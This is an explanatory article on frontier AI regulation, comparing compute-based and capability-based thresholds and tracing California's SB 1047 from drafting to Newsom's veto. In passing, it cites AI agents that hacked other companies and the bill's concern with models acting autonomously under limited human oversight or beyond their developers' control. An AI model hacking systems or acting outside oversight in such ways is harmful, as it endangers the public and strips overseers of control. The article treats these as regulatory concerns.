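# Regulating training data and compute or model capabilities in frontier AI law

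## What can a frontier AI law regulate?

A frontier AI law sets rules for the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains such rules, as does California's SB 53, enacted in 2025. The California legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators are concerned about large-scale harms such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons, or an AI system that its developers can no longer control.

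Every frontier AI law has one part that defines which models or developers it covers and another that lists what those developers must do. Legislators can base each part on what goes into a model (data, computing power, money) or on what the finished model can do. Inputs and capabilities become known at different times and to different people, so it helps to start with how a company makes a model.

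### From raw data to release

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a design for combining them. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's output is useful. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published an unusually full account of it.

Developing a model begins with training data, the text, code, images and other material from which the model learns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes how Meta took text from the web, removed duplicates, dropped sites with adult content or a lot of personal information, and used smaller models to grade what remained. The final mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The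 paper gives these proportions and methods, but readers cannot inspect the documents themselves. Outsiders usually know only what a developer publishes about its training data.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole dataset. A run of this size uses thousands of specialised chips, so the developer has to settle the model's size and the amount of data in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a company can therefore estimate the computation before training begins, and that a cloud provider can confirm the usage without seeing the model's design or data. EU law relies on these advance estimates. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate the computation before the main pretraining run starts, and to notify the Commission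 within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the AI Act's threshold.

Nobody knows at that point what the model will be able to do, but developers make forecasts. Meta, for example, trained several small models on each candidate data mix and used the results to predict how a large one would perform. During the run, developers can also track the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. They can't tell directly from either the forecasts or the loss whether the model will be able to do something specific, such as find security flaws in software.

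Post-training turns the pretrained model into a product. Meta's staff trained Llama on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. They also taught it to use tools, improved its coding and reasoning, and added safety measures. Many developers now also run large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued in December 2026 that this can substantially raise a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. A developer may therefore misjudge a model's abilities after post-training even with full knowledge of the pretraining run.

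Firm answers require evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. In an example for biological weapons from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices work through a simulation of the core steps with and without access to the model, and testers measure how much access raises the success rate. The result depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out the most the model can do. The developer owns the result and decides how much outsiders see. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, to examine internal data and interview staff about the pace of Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote afterwards that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating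 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

After release, anyone can try the model, and if the developer publishes the parameters, as Meta did, anyone with the hardware can train it further. Release therefore makes a model's capabilities easier for outsiders to study, but not the compute used to train it. Willison (2025) posted a note on his blog from a writer who said Anthropic had contacted him about a published piece to say that its Sonnet 3.7 model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. IT之家 reported that Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year fell below the same figure, many of them well below. Customers had been using those models for months without knowing this.

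### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that rate.

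For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. For Llama 3.1 405B, N is about 4.05 × 10^11 and D about 1.56 × 10^13, so:

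6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. Training the model would take about 200,000 A100s running at full speed for a week. Its training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and below California's threshold of 10^26. Meta could have crossed California's threshold by training the same model on about 41 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion.

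The formula gives equal weight to parameters and tokens. Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is more than twice the total for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which has nearly twice the parameters but was trained on only 9 trillion tokens. Both compute figures come from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. Data quality does not affect the total, because a trillion tokens of spam take as much compute to process as a trillion tokens of textbooks. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

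An outsider who doesn't know N and D can estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At peak speed, those chips would perform 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so the total would be 1.9 × 10^25 if the chips achieved 30% of it and 3.2 × 10^25 if they achieved 50%. Both estimates put GPT-4 above the EU line, but whether a model closer to a line crossed it would depend on the percentage of peak speed assumed.

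Researchers and regulators also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute and other companies fine-tune the same model many times. They wrote in 2024, and the 1% figure probably no longer holds for developers who run large-scale reinforcement learning. The Commission counts nearly all compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. A developer who has a model write 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The Commission excludes evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

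### Capability and risk

A capability is something a model can do when tested well, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Some industries limit risk directly. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A similar limit for AI might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to settle decisions, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk limits to help set them.

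A model's risk depends on how it is used and protected as well as on what it can do. If a model could give real help with a biological weapon, but its developer keeps it on secured servers, blocks the relevant requests and vets the few researchers who get full access, the risk may be modest. A much weaker model that a large employer uses to reject job applicants could discriminate against thousands of people without scoring high on any test of dangerous capabilities. Risk can also rise or fall without any change to a model's parameters, because it depends partly on conditions outside the model. Heim and Koessler list several: how many people want to do harm and how able they are, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope in an emergency.

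A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold for the AI Act's strictest class may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the class. Good safeguards are not grounds for removal, because the Commission treats them as a way of meeting the duties that apply to the class.

Compute is less directly linked to harm than capability is. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, describe each of these links as imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

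### Triggers and duties

A frontier AI law has a trigger, which is the test that decides whether it covers a model or developer, and duties, which are what it then requires. Arguments about whether to "regulate compute" or "regulate capabilities" often fail to separate the choice of trigger from the choice of duties. Heim and Koessler split the design of a rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value of the metric the rule applies above, and what developers above that value must do. The metric and its value make up the trigger, and the requirements are the duties.

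Nothing forces the two to match. A law can use compute to select models and then demand tests of what they can do, or select by ability and then demand disclosures about data. The AI Act, as the Commission explains it, has an example of every combination. ("Systemic risks" are the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.)

| | Duty about inputs | Duty about capabilities |
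|---|---|---|
| Trigger: an input | A developer expects to use more than 10^25 FLOP and must report its compute estimate to the Commission | A model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must evaluate it for systemic risks |
| Trigger: a capability | A model competently performs a wide range of tasks, and its developer must publish a summary of the training data | The Commission finds that a model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and its developer must evaluate it for systemic risks |

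The rows overlap in practice. The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, but the Commission thought it unworkable to list every relevant ability, so it uses an indicator based on more than 10^23 FLOP of training plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model's actual abilities can override this indicator. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, while a broadly competent model trained with less than 10^23 falls inside. The 10^25 threshold is likewise a presumption about capability, which a developer may try to rebut. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, can therefore describe the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", even though developers check an amount of computation before training.

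Developers are still working out how inputs and capabilities relate. In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of its own research process, and said one reason was to improve the chances of correlating inputs such as compute with outputs such as capabilities, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A developer can state how much compute it will use before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure, but compute tracks danger only loosely. Capability tracks danger much more closely, but testers can establish it only once there is a model to test, and largely under conditions the developer sets. Legislators have to decide which of the two should determine whom a law covers, and which should determine what those developers must do, while the relation between them is still unsettled.

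## What did California's SB 1047 set out to regulate?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Wiener's first draft selected models partly by compute and partly by capabilities, but the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used only compute and cost. The Legislature amended the bill ten times in between, and the changes most relevant here date from June and August.

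### How the definition of a covered model changed

The bill applied to "covered models". In the February draft, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), these included models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The draft also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers commonly use to compare leading models. A model that fell short on one particular benchmark was still covered if it had similar general capability.

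The compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech pointed out. That order imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers of models above the threshold. As training methods improve, a developer may later reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute and fall below any fixed threshold. The benchmark clause in the February draft would still have covered such a model.

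The clause needed a date because what 10^26 operations can achieve rises every year, but the early drafts handled the date badly. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, noted that the words "in 2024" had been left in the compute test by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them.

| | Introduced, February | Assembly committee, June | Final text, August |
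|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training cost | No test | Above $100 million | Above $100 million |
| Less compute, similar benchmark performance | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fine-tuned version of a covered model | No separate test | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |
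| Way out for models judged safe | Yes | No | No |
| Who could change the compute figure | The legislature | A new Frontier Model Division, from 2027 | The Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |

By 18 June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) set out the bill for its hearing, the benchmark clause had been removed and the $100 million floor added. In the spring, Wiener had assured senators that the duties would fall on a "very small handful" of developers, whose models cost more than $100 million, and that the vast majority of AI startups would have no new duties. His statement appears in the official analyses collected in *SB 1047* (2024), a page by the Californian news organisation CalMatters. But the text at that time contained no dollar figure, and the benchmark clause would have covered a startup that matched the leading models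 for $5 million. The two changes were probably linked, because writing the cost floor into the definition could make Wiener's assurance legally binding only if the benchmark clause was removed.

Timing was another good reason to drop the clause, whether or not it was the deciding one. Several of the bill's duties applied before training began, when a developer knows its planned compute but not how the model will score on benchmarks. Under the clause, a company planning to use well below 10^26 operations would have had to predict its model's benchmark results to know whether it needed a safety plan.

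Opponents mostly complained that the bill was vague and too broad. A coalition of trade associations objected that the early definition also covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users", and that the bill relied on novel concepts. The Assembly committee answered that critics had misunderstood the bill. It stressed that the $100 million floor was part of the definition and that only future legislation could change it.

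Because a model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost floor, the amount of compute needed to fall under the bill would rise as computation got cheaper. Encode Justice told legislators that a model of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million to develop and that no such model yet existed in public. At $100 million, or 10^18 operations per dollar, the two tests cover the same models. If the price halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and the effective threshold would become 2 × 10^26. The final text also raised the dollar figures in line with inflation every year from 2026.

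This limited what the state could do with its power to update the threshold. The June committee added that power to keep the definition up to date with technical developments. The final text required the Government Operations Agency to issue new compute figures by January 2027 and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause serious harm, along with federal thresholds and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the new figures. The agency could have lowered the compute figure to 10^25, but a model that cost $60 million to train would still have been outside the bill.

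### Fine-tuning and open models

Open models, which anyone can download and train further, raised a separate problem because a law has to decide who is responsible for the modified version. Always holding the original developer responsible would make it answer for changes it never saw, but always holding the person who made the changes responsible would give a student with a rented chip the same duties as a frontier laboratory.

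The June version set a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, three-tenths of the main threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute became the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less counted as a derivative of the original. In August Wiener added the $10 million floor to protect open-source developers further. Nathan Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The state agency could revise the compute figure for fine-tuning, but no agency could change the $10 million. Calvin also noted that an open model may already have undergone an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, so the August text counted only the fine-tuning that a person did themselves. He expected ordinary common law to deal with groups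 that split one large run between them to stay under the threshold.

### The exemption for safe models

The February draft also used capability to exempt models. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable mass-casualty weapons, attacks on infrastructure or similar harms in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. The ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

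One basis for the determination was that the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a determination. The developer then certified its reasoning under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. The California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" in the 16 April version of the bill.

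The Assembly committee deleted the exemption in June, among amendments that it said would "clarify and strengthen" the bill. This spared developers the difficult task of ruling out dangerous abilities in a model that did not yet exist. But after the change, a model's capabilities could neither bring it under the bill nor exempt it. Under the final text, the developer of a large model with no dangerous abilities had to write the same plans and hire the same auditors as every other developer above the threshold.

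### What developers had to do

The duties were a different matter. Almost everything the final text required of a developer concerned what the model might do, and most of it referred to "critical harm". The bill defined this as any of the following, where a covered model or its derivative caused the harm or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
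- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

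The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. To explain "ordinary person", Calvin gave the example of a model that combined obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a biological weapon. The exclusion would not apply just because specialists could have found each paper.

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training, the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. It did not include copies that other people had downloaded, and the Assembly committee reassured open-source developers that their models would contain no kill switch.

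The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the developer's protections, a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which the developer would order a shutdown. It also had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, such as someone removing the safeguards. The developer had to put a senior employee in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request.

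After training the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill required this assessment before any release and before any use beyond training and evaluation, so it also covered models kept for a company's own staff. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited both use and release.

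The wording of these duties moved from capability towards risk as the bill progressed. The February version required a developer to show that its model would lack a hazardous capability, or that safeguards would prevent critical harm from it. The final text dropped the term "hazardous capability" and used unreasonable risk as the standard throughout, with testing that took safeguards into account. It set no test score or level of ability at which a model became too dangerous.

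The bill would have held developers to a standard of "reasonable care". Earlier versions had demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. According to Calvin, Wiener changed the phrase because models can behave unexpectedly, nobody can foresee every harm, and courts already apply reasonable care in ordinary negligence cases. A court could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models. No single factor would have settled the matter. Because of the last factor, the standard would have risen or fallen with industry practice.

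From January 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The August amendments brought this date forward from 2028, although they loosened much else in the bill. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Such incidents included the theft of a model's parameters, or a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

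Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue for damages and court orders. Developers could also face civil penalties of up to 10% of the market cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. These penalties applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill therefore also based fines on an input, and the developer of a cheaply trained model would have faced a lower maximum penalty than the developer of an expensive one that did equal damage.

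One set of duties did concern inputs, but it applied to companies that rent out computing power. They would have had to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, assess whether those customers planned to train one, and be able to shut the work down. These duties covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

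Training data hardly appears in the bill. The bill did not require developers to disclose what data they used, where it came from or how they had filtered it, and it did not prohibit training on any particular material. It left companies to decide whether taking reasonable care might include removing, for example, virology papers. A separate bill in the same session, AB 2013, covered training data documentation.

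### Who asked for the August changes

Several of the looser terms in the final text came from negotiations with industry that summer. Wiener said the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" and that earlier changes had been made for the open-source community (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). The amendments removed the threat of perjury charges and limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger. They dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that some stakeholders considered excessive, and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency.

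Developers no longer had to specify their exact tests before training because, as Calvin put it, testing can be an iterative process. According to an official analysis for the Senate's final vote, the Assembly's amendments "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". The amendments did not win over the bill's largest opponents. Google and Meta disapproved of the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against it, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

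### Three invented models

The final definition is easiest to understand with examples. Assume that a dollar buys 10^18 operations, as in the calculation above.

Suppose a company spent $150 million training a general-purpose chatbot, using 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The model would exceed both thresholds, so the company would have every duty described above, even if tests showed that the chatbot was useless at both biology and hacking. A first violation that caused harm could cost the company up to $15 million in civil penalties, and a later one up to $45 million. If the company had paid a higher price per operation and got only 9 × 10^25 operations for the same $150 million, the bill would not have covered the model.

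Suppose a biotechnology startup trains a model on genetic sequences for $2 million, using 2 × 10^24 operations, and the model turns out to be very good at suggesting changes that make a virus more dangerous. The startup would have no duties under the bill, because the model is far below the bill's compute and cost thresholds. The deleted benchmark clause would probably have made no difference. It compared models on the tests commonly used for leading general-purpose models, and a model that only handles genetic sequences would do badly on those. The clause would have covered a general-purpose chatbot that matched the leading models but cost $20 million to train.

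A narrow exception would have applied if the biology model's maker had also developed a covered model. The company could not have stopped its employees from telling the Attorney General about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any of its models, including those that were not covered.

A third company downloads an open model and spends $40 million fine-tuning it with 4 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds both fine-tuning figures, but the outcome depends on the original model. If the original took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $200 million, it was a covered model, so the fine-tuned version is a new covered model and the third company has the full duties of a developer. If the original was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the fine-tuning clause does not apply, because it was limited to fine-tunes of covered models. The two training runs total 7.8 × 10^25 operations,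 still below the main threshold. Had the company spent $80 million instead, the combined total would have passed 10^26 operations and $100 million, but the bill did not specify whether to add the two runs together.

SB 1047 was less clear about smaller fine-tunes of a covered model than most summaries suggested. According to the blogger Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the fine-tuner is responsible if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and the original developer is responsible if it cost less. But the bill also had a compute threshold. A fine-tuner who spent $15 million on 1.5 × 10^25 operations would have met the bill's cost threshold but not its compute threshold, so the result would have remained a derivative of the original model. The bill's list of derivatives included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, a $1 million fine-tune was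 neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. This looks like a drafting mistake from the August amendments, and a court would have had to resolve it.

### The votes

The bill passed both houses comfortably, but it lost some support in the Senate between May and August. Official roll calls reproduced by CalMatters show that the Senate first approved it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Six of the nine senators opposed had not voted in May, and two, Josh Becker and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, had voted in favour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

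## Why was SB 1047 vetoed, and does the objection hold?

Governor Gavin Newsom explained his veto in a letter to the state Senate, the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act without Congress. But he disagreed with how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that the key question was whether a threshold should rest on "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model", or whether the state should evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of cost or computation.

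In his veto letter, Newsom argued that compute and cost are the wrong test, that smaller, specialised models may be just as dangerous, that the bill over-regulated large models doing harmless things, that it ignored where people deploy a system, and that it lacked an empirical basis. These objections call for different remedies, and some describe the bill's final text more accurately than others.

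### Compute and cost as the wrong test

Newsom described the bill's trigger correctly. But when he contrasted it with "actual risks," he left out the bill's duties, nearly all of which concerned what a model might do.

A law based on actual risk still requires regulators to identify the risky models. They can either require every developer to test its systems or examine only some systems, in which case they need an easy way to select them.

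The February draft had included an alternative to the compute threshold, a benchmark clause on models with "similar performance". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote in the spring of 2024 that the word "similar" negated the clarity of the compute figure, and asked legislators to strike the clause. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, complained of "undefined benchmarks" in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. By September the bill had lost the clause closest to what Newsom was asking for, probably in part because of complaints about scope.

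### Smaller, specialised models

Newsom was right that the bill would have missed some dangerous models, such as a startup's $2 million model for redesigning viruses. He cited no real example and wrote only that such models "may emerge", but the forecast was reasonable. Ashwinee Panda, in a comment reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, expected dangerous capabilities to appear in small models as more developers copied the leading laboratories' distillation methods. Most of Anthropic's general-purpose models from 2026 also fell below the bill's compute threshold, which is a related reason to doubt it.

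Even if small models are dangerous too, that doesn't mean California was better off with no rule, because a governor can sign one bill and ask for another. Michael Cohen, also quoted by Mowshowitz, said that Newsom could have started with the larger models and widened the law later, or told Wiener's office during the session that the bill did not go far enough. Newsom said a partial law could give the public "a false sense of security". That justifies a veto only if the harm from complacency would have outweighed the benefit of the safeguards, and he gave no evidence that it would.

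### Harmless uses and risky settings

Newsom said the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. This misdescribes the bill, which placed its duties on the model's developer. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties, and its use of the model would not have added to the developer's.

The complaint is stronger for large models that turn out to be harmless. After the Assembly committee deleted the exemption, the bill covered these models without exception. The exemption would have helped, but critics had attacked it too. The Foundation for American Innovation objected that developers had to claim it before training, when they could not always know a model's capabilities.

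Newsom also wrote, correctly, that the bill did not consider whether a system works in high-risk environments, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. But a law based on those questions would take a third approach, regulating how hospitals, banks or employers use a system rather than its inputs or capabilities. The law firm Covington & Burling saw a similarity between the letter and Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 law about AI in consequential decisions such as hiring and lending.

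Four invented models show how far the approaches differ when a law uses only one of them as its trigger.

| Model | Compute and cost, as in SB 1047 | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model that is very good at making viruses more dangerous, used in basic research | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Large chatbot with no dangerous abilities, answering shoppers' questions | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
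| Large chatbot that could help someone build a biological weapon, answering shoppers' questions | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Cheap model with limited abilities, helping to run a power grid | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Newsom's letter implies that a good law would cover the virus model and the grid model but not the harmless chatbot. No single trigger in the table does that. A capability trigger misses the grid model, and a use trigger probably misses the virus model. Newsom would have needed both triggers, but he didn't propose either in any detail.

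Rules on use offer little protection against the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because someone planning a mass-casualty attack will not obey them. Mowshowitz argued that once a capable model is public, people will put it to whatever use it allows, and that the developer of an open model cannot stop them. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, argued in Fortune (2024) that practical legislation should instead deal with particular uses, such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scams that clone a relative's voice. His argument is convincing for scams, where police can catch the culprit and courts can compensate the victim, but much less so for attacks that might kill thousands of people before anyone is arrested.

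Rules on use are not necessarily less burdensome either. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and critic of SB 1047, pointed out that California already required would-be state contractors to document every use of generative AI, and he feared that lawmakers would extend such paperwork to the whole economy.

### The demand for evidence

Newsom would not accept a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but presumably meant a study of how quickly AI capabilities have grown and where they are heading. SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as in Biden's executive order, was not based on such a study. According to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill*, no existing model had cost the $100 million needed to fall under the bill, so nobody could have measured how dangerous covered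 models were.

Eight House Democrats from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, had made a similar point in August. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" (quoted in Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

The bill allowed for better evidence as it emerged. The Government Operations Agency would have revised the compute figures and issued yearly guidance on preventing critical harms. The bill would have required this guidance to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and developers to consider the Institute's guidance directly. Newsom's letter names the Institute as a model of evidence-based work.

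Evidence about models that do not exist yet is also necessarily limited. A state that wants to act before a catastrophe, as Newsom said he did, has to rely partly on forecasts.

Immature testing is a bigger problem for a law that uses model capabilities to decide whom it covers than for SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a poor test would have weakened a developer's safety assessment, but the developer would still have had to secure the model, publish a safety protocol and hire an auditor. If a law covers only developers whose models test above a capability threshold, a poor test can exempt a developer from all of these requirements.

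### The critics' case on scope

The letter does not mention open models, which were many developers' main concern. Early versions of the bill required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and prominent opponent of the bill, argued that this duty would discourage open-source work, according to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*. Amendments had by then largely dealt with the problem, as Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei*.

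The remaining difficulty was later modification, because the duty of reasonable care extended to a model's derivatives. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in the law school's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that developers who release their code openly find it "essentially impossible" to track what others change.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, ban customers and fix mistakes. If it publishes the model's parameters, it loses this control over the copies it has given away, and other people can train them to stop refusing. So under SB 1047, a developer might have been able to lawfully offer a model with a dangerous ability behind safeguards on its own servers, but probably could not have lawfully published the parameters.

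Supporters could answer that the risk really is greater when anyone can remove the safeguards. That is a good answer, but supporters who give it must accept that the same standard would have been much harder for open developers to meet. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out large companies, academics and nonprofits that build on open source. Few academics or nonprofits could have spent $100 million on a training run, so they were more likely to be hurt by losing access to models that Meta or others might have decided not to publish.

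Critics also thought it unjust to hold developers responsible for what users do. The Foundation for American Innovation cited the case of MafiaBoy, a 15-year-old who knocked Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline in 2000. Nobody held Microsoft responsible for the attacks. The comparison is weaker for the harms at issue in SB 1047, because a personal computer in 2000 did not supply expertise that the boy lacked, and a future model might. The bill's final text also required developers only to take reasonable care.

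The complaint about vague standards was partly right. Eight organisations asked for a veto in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They noted that the bill priced training at the "average market prices of cloud compute", although large customers negotiate rates and discounts. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations costs $110 million and is covered. If the average price is 10% lower, the same run costs $99 million and is not covered. This uncertainty would have mattered to a company close to the threshold, but not to a startup with a $5 million budget.

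The coalition mainly objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and it called the harms "entirely theoretical". In September 2026, Newsom ordered work on measures resembling parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch" and independent checks on developers. The Office of the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that hacked other companies and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI.

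### The supporters' replies

Supporters thought the high threshold protected small firms. A founder could tell from the training budget, without running any tests, that the bill did not apply. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whose comments Mowshowitz collected, said there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping barriers to entry low for startups. Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the bill, thanked Newsom after the veto for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noticed that this contradicted Newsom's letter, in which he had complained that the bill left small models out.

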